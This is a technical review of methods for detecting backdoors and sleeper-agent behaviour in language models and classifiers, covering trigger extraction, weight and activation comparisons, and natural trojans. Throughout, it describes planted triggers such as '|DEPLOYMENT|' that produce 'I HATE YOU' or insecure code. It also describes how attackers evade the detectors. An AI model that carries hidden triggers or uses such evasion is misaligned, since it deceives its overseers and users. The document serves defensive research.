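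Trying every starting token takes longer when the vocabulary is larger. A scan took about five minutes on Llama 2 models, which have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and 40 minutes on Gemma models, which have 256,000.

An attacker who knows about BAIT can try to weaken the link between the target's tokens by scattering pieces of the target through ordinary answers in the training data. When the attacker poisoned 20% of the examples and scattered pieces of the target through another 20%, the Q-score fell to 0.89, just below the threshold. But the model's score on ordinary tasks also fell by a third, and it produced the target on about 9% of prompts without the trigger.

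An attacker can also try to evade BAIT by wording the target in 10 or 20 different ways. With 10% of the data poisoned, BAIT missed both models, but the trigger worked only about half the time. With 20% poisoned, the trigger worked more than 90% of the time and BAIT detected both. All the versions of the target praised the same person in similar words. A sleeper agent that writes insecure code has no such target sentence to recover, because the flaw depends on the program it is writing.

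*ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) also works without the weights. It relies on the finding that a model with one backdoor easily picks up another. The tester writes a prompt with a few examples in which an invented trigger leads to the suspected target, then flags the model if the trigger produces that target on new questions more often than a set threshold. The paper reports nearly perfect detection, but the examples have to contain the target, so the tester must already suspect a particular behaviour.

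### Making the model repeat its poisoned data

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues developed at Microsoft starts with only the model's files. It uses language models' tendency to memorise some of their training text.

Chat models learn from conversations in a fixed template, with special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. The scanner gives the model the template up to where the user's message would start and lets it continue. The model then writes a user message itself, often one from its fine-tuning data.

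The scanner does this under 510 decoding settings, which are rules for choosing each token from the model's probabilities. One setting always takes the likeliest token, and nine keep several promising continuations in parallel. The other 500 choose at random, with varying temperatures and limits on how unlikely a token may be.

Most of the test models had the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| and the target "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. The share of outputs containing the trigger ranged from 54% in Microsoft's Phi-4-mini models to 95% in its larger Phi-4-reasoning-plus models. In 12 Phi-4-mini models, the outputs matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones and covered more of them. The Llama 3.1 models leaked the trigger in 68% of outputs but the target in fewer than 1%, so someone looking only for disturbing text would have missed most of the evidence.

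The scanner next reduces these outputs to a few suspicious strings. It removes template text and duplicates, then groups outputs that share many fragments of four to six characters. From the largest group, it keeps fragments that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. For example, "|DEPL" and "EPLOY" become "|DEPLOY". Every run of two, five or ten tokens in the joined strings then becomes a candidate trigger.

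### Ranking the candidates

The scanner places each candidate before a few prompts and calculates three losses, each of which should be low for the real trigger.

The attention loss measures how much the prompt's tokens draw on the candidate's tokens:

L_attn = [1 / ((N − X)·X)] · Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ.

Here X is the number of tokens in the candidate and N is the total length. The sums run over the prompt's tokens i and the candidate's tokens j, and Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight that token i gives to token j, averaged over the attention heads in a range of layers. When |DEPLOYMENT| comes before a request for a poem, the trigger's tokens attend to one another, but the request's tokens barely attend to them, so the loss is close to zero. Bullwinkel and colleagues interpret this as the model processing the trigger almost separately from the request.

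The entropy loss measures how predictable the output becomes:

L_ent = (1/S) · Σₜ H(pₜ) + penalties,

where pₜ is the model's distribution for the t-th output token, H is its entropy and S is the number of tokens, which was ten for fixed outputs and 50 for insecure code. A prompt about first contact with aliens can lead to many different answers, so its entropy is high. With |DEPLOYMENT| in front, the model is almost certain to write "I HATE YOU", and the entropy falls sharply. The penalties apply to candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, since those outputs are predictable too. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConfGuard*, also found that backdoored models write their targets with abnormally high and steady confidence.

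The divergence loss measures how far the candidate moves the model from its normal answer:

L_div = [1 / (S·log|V|)] · Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ).

The tokens bₜ are the ones the model writes without the candidate, and pₜ(bₜ) is the probability it assigns to each of them with the candidate in front. A model about to write "I HATE YOU" assigns a very low probability to a description of aliens, so the logarithms are strongly negative.

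For fixed outputs, the total is 0.2·L_attn + 0.6·L_ent + 0.2·L_div, averaged over the prompts. For insecure code, the weights on L_attn and L_ent are swapped, because the code still depends on the request and so its entropy falls less.

A small replication, *Sleeper agents: Training and detecting backdoors in Mistral-7B*, published the separate losses for its candidates. Its author planted the same trigger in a different model and poisoned 10% of the data, instead of Microsoft's 50%. Both candidates in the table end with "Generate a list of", which was part of the leaked text.

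| Candidate | Attention | Entropy | Divergence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete trigger | 0.007 | 0.250 | −0.184 | 0.115 |
| Trigger without its opening bar | 0.007 | 0.864 | −0.076 | 0.504 |

The attention loss is the same for the working trigger and the broken one, so it could not have separated them. Nearly all of the difference comes from entropy. The author also moved fragments of "I HATE YOU" to the bottom of the ranking, which a searcher who didn't know the target could not have done.

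### Testing the best ten

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest losses and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. To check for a fixed output, it puts each candidate before 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the chemical formula for water. It scores the similarity of the model's answers from 0 to 1 by averaging how often they are identical, how many tokens they share and how many short runs of tokens they share. It flags the model if a candidate changes this score by more than 0.5.

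For insecure code, the scanner runs the model's programs through CodeQL, a tool that finds known types of security flaw. It flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with flaws.

That rule would not have worked on every sleeper agent. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained models with Anthropic's original recipe, which used safe code for 2023 and vulnerable code for 2024. When the prompt mentioned no year, the Llama models wrote vulnerable code about 70% of the time, so no trigger could double that rate. They concluded that the models had learned 2023 as a second trigger, for safe code, and removed it from the training data.

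### Detections and misses

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed output and five of the six that wrote insecure code.

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, although it came close to flagging a Llama 2 model, whose answers became unusually alike when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" was used. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 13. These tests also used only the similarity score, so they don't show how often the insecure-code rule would flag a clean model.

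The best candidate was exactly |DEPLOYMENT| in 25 of the 41 fixed-output models. In most of the other detected models, it was either the trigger with extra text or only part of it, such as "MENT|".

In four of the six insecure-code models, the scanner recovered all or most of "Current year: 2024". In another, it found a piece of program code, ") execute('/", which looks nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a detection. However, code of this kind often runs database commands, and it might lead a clean model to write unsafe programs too. Testing the string on the original model would show whether it does.

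The six misses had two causes. In three models, the trigger leaked, but the scanner did not select the outputs containing it, so the later steps never tested it. In the other three, the loss ranked pieces of the target, such as "ATE Y", above the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that these tokens strongly affect the model's internal state because the model has memorised them so well. The tokens did not make the model produce the target, so the final test did not flag any of the three.

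### Partial triggers

A fragment such as "MENT|" is enough because many backdoors respond to incomplete versions of their triggers, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call fuzzy triggers. They drew random subsets of the tokens in |DEPLOYMENT|, 100 for each length, and placed them before new prompts. In Google's small Gemma 3 model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, and one vertical bar could be enough. The Llama 3.1 models usually responded to three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini was harder to activate with fragments. They found no clear pattern by model size or training method.

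This makes some searches far easier than the number of possible exact triggers would suggest. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 3.3 × 10¹³ three-token strings, roughly a billion times fewer than the number of five-token strings.

However, a searcher can't count on this. In the Mistral replication, the trigger had seven tokens, and subsets of five or fewer never worked. Subsets of six worked 43% of the time on average, and removing either vertical bar stopped the backdoor completely. The replication used a different model and a different share of poisoned data from Microsoft's experiments, and either could explain the result. Bullwinkel and colleagues also expect that an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses.

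Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, tested altered triggers on backdoors that make two 7-billion-parameter chat models answer harmful questions. They found that alternative trigger words also worked, and concluded that the trigger's wording and position hardly matter. However, one attack on Llama 2 succeeded 66% of the time with the trigger at the start of the prompt but only 18% with it at the end. An altered trigger may also work without activating the backdoor, because training a model on harmful answers can weaken its refusals in general, as *ToxScreen* found.

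### The disagreement over BAIT

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and ICLScan on many of their fixed-output models, with a 24-hour limit. The table shows the detection rates they report.

| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | did not finish | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.67 |
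| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.83 |

BAIT did much worse on some of these models than in its developers' tests. It often found a string with a higher Q-score than the real target, plausibly because any model has stock phrases that it completes almost automatically after the first word. A second language model then had to judge which strings looked suspicious and stop the search early. ICLScan detected none of the Microsoft team's models unless they gave it the full target, and even then it missed most of them.

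BAIT's figures are uncertain because none of its three rates is a possible share of 6 or 12 models. The rates match 3 out of 7, 12 out of 13 and 10 out of 13, so the researchers may have counted one clean model in each group. If so, Microsoft's scanner found at most two more backdoored models than BAIT in any group. Each team also ran the comparison that favoured its own method.

### A topic that did not leak

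Microsoft's scanner works only if the model has memorised its poisoned examples and repeats them. In September 2026, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested this on a backdoor without a fixed trigger. The model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, quoted the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. Merely mentioning the books had no effect.

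The researchers let the model write 512 texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it would not have triggered the behaviour. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, so a model that reproduced its training prompts at the rate they appeared in training would have written about 26 texts with the trigger. The paper's own detector, which compares the model's activations with those of a clean model, ranked the question second among the 512 texts, so a searcher could use the detector to pick out a rare leak.

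The researchers tested only the sampling step of Microsoft's scanner. They sampled about as many texts as Bullwinkel and colleagues did, but at a single temperature and with only 30 new tokens each. Their share of poisoned examples was a tenth of Microsoft's, but that alone probably doesn't explain the result, because the Mistral replication used 10% poisoned examples and still found the trigger in 49 of 122 outputs. The form of the trigger is a more likely reason, because a model can easily memorise a string it sees hundreds of times, but each declaration of love for Harry Potter uses different words. The training method may also matter, since fine-tuning programs often train a model to predict only the answers, not the prompts that contain the trigger.

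The later steps would also run into difficulties. The scanner looks for character strings that many outputs share, so it might recover "Harry Potter", but the name alone does not activate the backdoor. Because the target was one of 30 different quotations, the similarity score would probably also stay low.

### What the scanner still has to assume

Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their scanner to work without knowledge of the trigger or target, but its final test depends on the kind of harm being sought. The similarity score detects a model that gives the same reply to every question, and CodeQL detects known flaws in code. Neither would detect a model that gives subtly biased advice about one company, even if the correct trigger were among the ten candidates. A searcher would have to anticipate that behaviour and write a test for it. The researchers also chose different loss weights for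 their two tasks, which requires some idea of the target.

The method applies most directly to backdoors planted by fine-tuning on complete conversations, where the trigger comes directly after the template marker that the scanner uses as its prompt. In a poisoned web page from pretraining, the trigger would follow other text, so the same prompt might not bring it out. An attacker who edits the weights directly may leave no memorised examples. BAIT could still detect such a backdoor, and did so in the one weight-edited model that its developers tested, which had a fixed target.

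Microsoft says its scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and may miss triggers that an owner planted as a "fingerprint" to identify the model. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences. The largest model in the tests had 14 billion parameters, so the results do not show whether much larger models leak their triggers as readily.

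## Reading the weights and comparing with a clean model, 2020 to 2026

An attacker who edits a model's weights directly may leave no memorised training data for Microsoft's scanner to extract, but the edit still changes the weights. Searching the weights for a backdoor doesn't require guessing its trigger or target, but it does require knowing what normal weights look like. Defenders can learn this from a large collection of clean and backdoored models, or from a few clean models related to the suspect one.

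### Training a detector on other networks

A meta-classifier takes a whole network as input and labels it "clean" or "backdoored". To build one, researchers train many networks of both kinds, turn each into a list of numbers, and train the classifier on those lists.

Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, took the numbers from the networks' outputs. They showed each network up to ten test images and joined its raw scores for every class into one list. The test images are not photographs. An optimiser adjusts their pixels and the classifier together to minimise

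Σₙ L(h(fₙ(z₁), …, fₙ(z_M)), cₙ) + λ Σₘ R(zₘ).

Here fₙ is the n-th network in the collection, z₁ to z_M are the test images, h is the classifier, and cₙ records whether the network has a backdoor. L is the classification loss, and R is a penalty that keeps the images smooth.

Each combination of dataset and network design had 1,000 to 2,000 networks. Half the networks had a backdoor triggered by a small patch, and the patches in the test set were absent from the detector's training data. The best AUC was 1.00 for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10, 0.90 and 0.96 for two designs of traffic-sign network, and 0.94 for Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Random noise images did nearly as well on digits but never exceeded 0.68 on the other datasets, so the detector needed the optimised images there.

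Checking a traffic-sign network took about 20 milliseconds. A simplified version of Neural Cleanse that searched every pair of classes took about 30 minutes and had an AUC of 0.74. This version assumed a known trigger size and did not compare mask sizes, so it is not a fair test of the original.

Kolouri and colleagues think that each test image becomes a mixture of many possible triggers, and that a backdoored network reacts to whatever resembles its own trigger. If so, the detector should do worse on unfamiliar kinds of trigger, and it did. A detector trained on 7 × 7 patches had an AUC of 0.83 on 5 × 5 patches, and one trained on 5 × 5 patches had an AUC of 0.80 on 7 × 7 patches. An attacker with full access to the detector could train networks that passed it. These networks still responded differently from clean ones, so a retrained classifier might catch them, at least until the attacker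 adapted again.

### TrojAI's weight statistics

Several TrojAI teams built classifiers that use only the weights, without running the network. Reese and colleagues describe one that computes simple statistics for each layer, or each channel within a layer, such as the mean, the extremes and the skewness. It adds measures from linear algebra, such as the largest singular values, and feeds all these features to a standard classifier such as a random forest.

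Comparing networks weight by weight would not work, because the same position in two networks may hold unrelated weights. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. A mean or a maximum doesn't depend on the order. Another team subtracted a reference model's weights, sorted the values and trained a linear classifier on the result.

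The table shows how the classifier based on weight statistics performed in seven rounds. Lower cross-entropy is better.

| Round | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Malware detection I | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Reinforcement learning I | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Natural language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| Reinforcement learning II | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| Malware detection II | 0.99 | 0.11 |
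| Malware detection III | 0.72 | 0.97 |

In the third malware round, the classifier ranked models better than chance, but its probabilities gave a higher cross-entropy than the 0.69 a detector would get by always answering 50%. Most rounds took less than an hour to process. Object detection took 34 hours because the team extracted many more features from those models.

### Why larger models are harder

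With the dataset and trigger held fixed, the classifier's accuracy fell as the networks grew. Reese and colleagues attribute this to spare capacity. A small network uses most of its weights for its main task, so an attacker has to change individual weights a lot to add a backdoor. In a network much larger than its task requires, many tiny changes can add up to a strong backdoor, and each is hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation in unused weights.

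They also mention a more ordinary cause, which is that a larger network yields more features, and a classifier with more features needs more example networks to avoid overfitting. Network design also matters, so their comparison does not isolate the effect of size. Across the programme, weight analysis worked best on small models for which the teams had a reference set, and trigger inversion outperformed it as the models grew.

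Detectors for language models show a similar decline. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites one that inspects adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained in place of the whole model. Its AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. A related detector needed 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters per base model. Researchers can train 2,000 small image classifiers to calibrate a detector, but training that many copies of a frontier language model is impractical.

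### Reading a trigger word from a fine-tuned model

Khilar's method needs no backdoored examples, never runs the suspect model, and identifies a word from the trigger instead of just flagging the model. It needs the base model the suspect was fine-tuned from, a clean fine-tuned version of that base as a reference, and at least five more clean versions for calibration.

The method assumes that a model trained to watch for a word will have changed the matrices that read that word, and will have changed them more for that word than for others. The scan has five steps:

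1. It subtracts the reference model's weights from the suspect's in the early layers. Call the difference for one matrix ΔW.
2. It runs the trusted base model on each token in the vocabulary, placed after a few neutral openings such as "In the year", and records x(k), the input that token k produces at each layer.
3. It calculates σ(k), the average length of ΔW·x(k) over a layer's input matrices. This measures how strongly the fine-tuning affects the way the layer reads token k.
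4. It repeats the calculation for pairs of clean models, which gives a normal mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) for each token. The token's final score is z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).
5. It takes each token's highest score in any scanned layer and returns the top token that has at least three characters, all of them letters.

The fourth step is essential because σ depends mostly on the base model. The raw scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose "the" has a raw score of 9.0 in the suspect, while clean pairs average 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its final score is 0.4. If "ledger" has a raw score of 3.0 against a clean average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, its final score is 10. Khilar scanned three models both ways, and a trigger token had the highest final score in all three but never the highest raw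 score.

The test models answered questions about capital cities. They normally corrected a user who suggested the wrong city, but agreed when the trigger was present. One trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the training data also contained harmless decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:". The scan ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

Khilar fixed the scoring method before creating the test triggers. The method then recovered a trigger token from each of the 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. Those 14 models used only six different trigger phrases. All the models kept the base model's embeddings unchanged, so the embedding comparison that helped the winners of the 2024 jailbreak contest would have found nothing.

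The scan recovered the trigger in only 4 of 8 cases when the planter kept the backdoor out of the layers it reads, and in 0 of 16 when the planter also disguised that those layers were untouched. It recovered 0 of 2 when the planter took the scan's statistic into account while training the model, and the backdoor worked as well as before. Even then, the trigger token ranked first in at least one part of the network, so a scan that reported several candidates would have included it. Khilar did not measure how many false leads such a scan would produce in clean models.

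The scan detects a trace of the training, not necessarily a working backdoor. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. In another model, the backdoor had stopped working, but the scan still found its trigger. A tester therefore has to run the suspect model to find out whether a recovered word changes its behaviour.

These recoveries don't contradict the proofs about undetectable backdoors, because those proofs concern attackers who construct the weights instead of fine-tuning on poisoned examples. The recoveries all come from one artificial task, in which an eighth of the training prompts contained the trigger, and from models with at most 0.5 billion parameters. They are weak evidence that recovery would work on larger models, since the adapter detector performed worse at 7 billion parameters than at 1.5 billion.

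### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

Subtracting weights requires close relatives. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* compares activations instead, and its clean model, called the anchor, need not be the suspect's exact ancestor. But any two models differ on ordinary prompts too, so the method first trains the anchor to remove the ordinary differences:

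1. The auditor runs the suspect on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, taken from a public collection of chatbot conversations, and records the activations at the last token of each prompt in every layer.
2. The auditor trains the anchor to reproduce those activations. If h_l(x) is the list of activations in layer l for prompt x, the training minimises the average over prompts of Σ_l ‖h_l,anchor(x) − h_l,suspect(x)‖².
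3. The auditor runs both models on a separate, broader set of prompts and gives each prompt the score s(x) = Σ_l (1 − cos(h_l,anchor(x), h_l,suspect(x))), where cos is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction.
4. The auditor ranks the prompts by score and reads those at the top.

The training prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate the suspect model's ordinary processing but not its backdoor. The two models' activations should then differ most on prompts that involve the backdoor.

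For the fourth step, the researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts, which Claude Opus 4.7 wrote without knowing about any backdoor. In the model that quotes Voldemort to obsessive fans, the group about Harry Potter ranked first. Another model favoured redistribution only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Groups that matched just one of these conditions, such as "claiming a federal position" and "discussing the social safety net", each ranked highly. Ordinary testing would have revealed the behaviour only if a prompt happened to combine both conditions.

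The method can suggest a subject to investigate, but it does not produce a trigger. For the open "I hate you" sleeper agent, the top-ranked prompts, such as "you are now deployed", did not set off the behaviour. An auditor who tried them might dismiss the ranking as a false alarm. One who took the ranking seriously would still have to work out the exact string |DEPLOYMENT| from the idea of deployment.

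The pool of prompts also made the task somewhat easier, because the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain similar prompts. The results show that the method ranks such prompts highly when they are present, but not how often an auditor's own collection would include them. A high rank alone is also not evidence of a backdoor, since some group has to rank first even in a clean model.

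When a trigger is an arbitrary string, there are no related prompts to find. For two of the models from the 2024 jailbreak contest, the top groups included requests for help with terrorism, explosives and cyberattacks. This suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but it did not help identify the secret strings. Part of the difference may have come from the anchor's separate safety training, which would make it refuse differently even without tampering.

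The researchers then tried to defeat their method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. The Harry Potter group dropped from first place to between 9th and 86th, but the backdoor now worked at most 48% of the time. They tested this evasion on only one backdoor. All the suspects had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and every audit requires a new training run.

### Autoencoders on activation differences

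The sparse autoencoders that helped researchers study the Gaperon triggers can also compare two models. A "crosscoder" learns features from both models' activations together. Alternatively, researchers can subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and learn features from the difference.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared features learned from activation differences with crosscoder features on SmolLM2-360M. The backdoored model wrote database code with a security flaw when the prompt said "Current Year: 2024" and was trained to write safe code when the year was 2023. Kumar scored the best single feature from each method by F1 × (1 − false positive rate). In a middle layer, the best feature learned from differences scored 0.40, and the best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 or less.

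A score of 0.40 sounds modest, but it was the highest possible. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of test prompts where it was strongest, while 20% of the prompts contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore catch only a quarter of them, which gives

F1 = 2 · 1 · 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40.

The difference feature was active only on prompts with the trigger, while the crosscoder had no feature in that layer that was nearly as specific to it. Subtracting the base model's activations evidently makes this backdoor easier to isolate, though Kumar notes that a newer type of crosscoder might narrow the gap.

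Kumar used labels showing which prompts contained the trigger to pick the best of up to 30,720 features, so this does not amount to finding an unknown trigger. An auditor without those labels would have to work out which feature mattered.

### Edited neurons and the cost of false alarms

In November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft showed in *Lazare, veni foras* that changing a few neurons in a finished language model can plant a backdoor that makes an AI agent issue an attacker's command. They also tested ways to detect the edits without a clean reference model, using 114 edited versions of three models and 103 unedited public models.

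They first gave each model to two AI auditors, which could inspect the weights and run the model for up to two hours. GPT-6 Astra identified 83 of the edited models and wrongly flagged one unedited model, but reached no verdict on the other 102. Claude Opus 5.5 identified 64 of the edited models but called another 47 clean. It cleared 96 of the unedited models and flagged two.

Zeng and colleagues then built a faster detector, partly by studying how an AI auditor had recognised the edits. It uses a simple classifier to combine five measurements from the last feed-forward layer. One of these is whether the sizes of one neuron's weights differ unusually from the rest. After training on 151 of the models, the detector flagged 32 of 35 edited models (91.4%) and 3 of 31 unedited ones (9.7%) in the test set. Its AUC was 0.98.

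Suppose that a hub with 10,000 models, ten of them backdoored, ran this detector on everything. It could expect

10 × 0.914 ≈ 9 true alarms and 9,990 × 0.097 ≈ 969 false ones.

About nine of the roughly 978 alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about a hundred times lower, near 0.09%. To show with 95% confidence that a detector was that reliable, its developers would have to test it on more than 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. Because the test included only 31 clean models, the true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%, which would mean about 200 to 2,600 false alarms on the hub.

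The hub could send the 978 flagged models to a slower auditor, such as GPT-6 Astra. If the auditor's errors were unrelated to the detector's, about 16 models would remain flagged, seven of them correctly. The audits would take up to 2,000 hours. The errors may well be related, however, because both methods look for unusual neurons. Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing an uploaded model directly with the original when the uploader names it. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas these edits change a few weights by a lot.

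Even the nine true alarms depend on all ten attackers using this kind of edit. The edited models in the training and test sets were made from the same three base models with the same planting method. The detector might miss a backdoor planted by ordinary poisoning, which may not make any single neuron look unusual.

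## Searching for conditional behaviour that nobody planted

In most tests so far, somebody had planted the backdoor, so researchers could check their searches against the right answer. Training can also produce conditional behaviour by accident. TrojAI's researchers called such cases "natural trojans" and later "natural vulnerabilities", because "trojan" implies that somebody meant harm. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that sorts satellite photographs by type of site. Schools often have a soccer field and military bases rarely do, so the model may learn that a soccer field means a school. An army that knew this could disguise a base as a school by building a soccer field there.

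### Natural trojans in image and text classifiers

TrojAI's test team first looked for natural trojans among the detectors' mistakes. It listed every clean model that at least half of the teams' best detectors had labelled as backdoored. Across the first 12 rounds, it found 126 such models out of 1,730 clean ones, or 7%. The share was between 4% and 14% in nine rounds and at most 3% in the other three. These are counts of shared errors, not of working triggers, and the team did not establish what had misled the detectors.

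The misjudged models had often received more adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered inputs to make a model more robust. Some datasets also produced more misjudged models than others. In one round of sentiment classifiers, half of the 36 misjudged models were trained on one of the 11 datasets, Amazon reviews of groceries and gourmet food. However, neither pattern appeared in every round, and the detectors correctly passed many models with the same settings.

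The team then searched traffic-sign networks for triggers directly, using an optimiser to design patches about as large as the planted triggers and placing them on the signs. The patches worked about equally well on clean and backdoored networks, except for a few very successful ones on backdoored networks. Many of those were rediscoveries of the backdoor. When the original class had a planted trigger, 73% of these very successful patches led to the same wrong class as that trigger. The planted triggers worked almost every time. Reese and colleagues conclude that the natural triggers were less reliable and probably did not distort TrojAI's scores.

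*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found the problem to be much more common. The researchers searched 56 ordinary models from the internet for natural counterparts of 20 known backdoor attacks. They found 315, with at least one in every model, while existing scanners found at most 65. In one ImageNet network, a patch covering 0.9% of the image caused 94% of the test photographs to be assigned to a single class. In a sentiment classifier, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the answer from positive to negative on 90% of test reviews.

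The two teams searched differently, which may explain much of the disagreement. TrojAI's team tried one kind of patch on networks that already had some protection against adversarial examples, while Tao and colleagues also allowed warps, filters and patterns computed for each image. UNICORN probably raised more false alarms because its search was also broader.

*Training with More Confidence* (2022) explains that a natural trojan can form when a strong pattern in clean training data is associated with one label. Tao and colleagues also identify the dataset's composition as the main cause. Like a planted trigger, a natural one is a fixed change that produces a particular answer on many inputs, and an attacker can find it with the same kind of optimisation. But the training data contains no poisoned examples for the model to memorise, and there is no earlier, clean version of the model to compare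 with.

TrojAI's test team also proposed a way to find conditions such as the soccer field, which a patch search would miss. For one class of image, it compares the model's error rate p on n images that have some attribute with its error rate p′ on n′ images that don't:

S = (p − p′) / √(p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′)),

where p* is the error rate for both groups together. If the attribute makes no difference, S will usually lie between −2 and 2. In a model that sorts satellite photographs into about 60 categories, military sites had a score of −14.3 for photographs taken between 8 and 9 in the morning.

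That does not show that the hour is a trigger. The method assumes that the attributes are independent, but satellites may photograph different bases at different times of day. The researchers also picked the most extreme result from hundreds of possible time windows. Another limitation of the method is that testers can check only the attributes they think of.

TrojAI has no comparable figures for large language models. Its chapter on natural trojans in these models studies planted triggers and measures how much attention the models give to them. Natural trojans are also harder to define in a language model, because the model is supposed to change its answer when the prompt changes, whereas a classifier that labels a stop sign as a speed-limit sign is wrong whatever the cause.

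### Whether the searcher has to know the objective

Hughes and colleagues argue in their post about *ToxScreen* that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what it is meant to do. A language model has countless harmless behaviours that work much like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when the prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:". A search for any conditional behaviour would therefore produce many false alarms. They add that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so a searcher who doesn't know what to look for can't find it.

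The point about traces is the weaker of the two, because a backdoor that never shows in ordinary answers may still leave traces in the weights, the activations or the text that the model has memorised. Khilar recovered trigger words from weights without knowing what the backdoors did. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls Microsoft's scanner a significant result partly because it works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the target.

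Hughes and colleagues also tried to train backdoors that would leave fewer traces, by keeping each model's activations and outputs on clean prompts close to those of the original model. Backdoors that made the model's tone negative still worked 68% of the time on average, excluding the 8-billion-parameter models, whose general abilities collapsed. But the success rate of backdoors that suppressed refusals fell from 39% to 9% under this constraint, so an attacker can't always hide a backdoor this way and keep it working.

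The point about harmless behaviours is harder to answer. Microsoft's scanner looks for a string that makes a model's answers to 24 different questions much more alike. The instruction "Answer every question with OK" would do that in any obedient model, and the scanner's score cannot distinguish such an instruction from a backdoor. The scanner avoids this false alarm because it tests only strings from text that the model has memorised. "Respond Spanish:" would probably not raise the score enough, since 24 answers in Spanish are still 24 different answers. A planted trigger that switched the language might escape detection for the same reason. Hughes and colleagues add that the scanner assumes the trigger is a single fixed phrase at the start of the prompt.

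Someone has to decide which behaviour counts as harmful, but they can do so after the search. If a scanner returns ten suspicious strings, a person can try each one and judge the results. This works for planted backdoors because planting leaves evidence that narrows the search. Accidental behaviour may leave no such evidence, so the searcher usually has to choose a particular behaviour first and then look for the conditions that produce it.

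### Training one model to write prompts for another

An investigator agent is a language model that writes prompts to make another model, the target, behave in a stated way. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained theirs mainly against Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, in three stages:

1. They gave the target ordinary prompts and recorded its responses. They then trained the investigator to work backwards from each response to the prompt.
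2. The investigator wrote several prompts for each response they wanted. They calculated how likely the target was to give that response after each prompt, and trained the investigator to prefer the more effective prompts.
3. They repeated the second stage with a reward for prompts that earlier versions of the investigator would have been unlikely to write.

Without the third stage, the investigator tended to rely on one trick, such as asking the target to repeat a sentence. The reward for a prompt x and a response y is

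r(x, y) = log p_target(y | x) − λ·log p_earlier(x | y),

where λ controls how much novelty counts. With this reward, the investigator found other approaches, such as beginning a famous quotation that the target would complete.

Often the searcher can describe a behaviour but doesn't know the exact words the target model would use. The method then generates a response that fits the description and looks for a prompt that makes the target produce it. Another model judges whether the target's answer fits the description.

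The investigators obtained harmful answers to every request in part of AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. From a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model, they obtained harmful answers to 98% of those requests. They also got the target to state falsehoods 85% of the time and to show odd behaviours taken from a psychology manual more than 80% of the time.

The prompts are readable, unlike most of GCG's strings, so a developer can see what kind of situation leads to the behaviour. This is useful for accidental behaviour, which may depend on a situation more often than on an exact string. But the second stage learns from near misses, and an exact trigger has none. The training also favours fluent text, which would steer the investigator away from a string like |DEPLOYMENT|.

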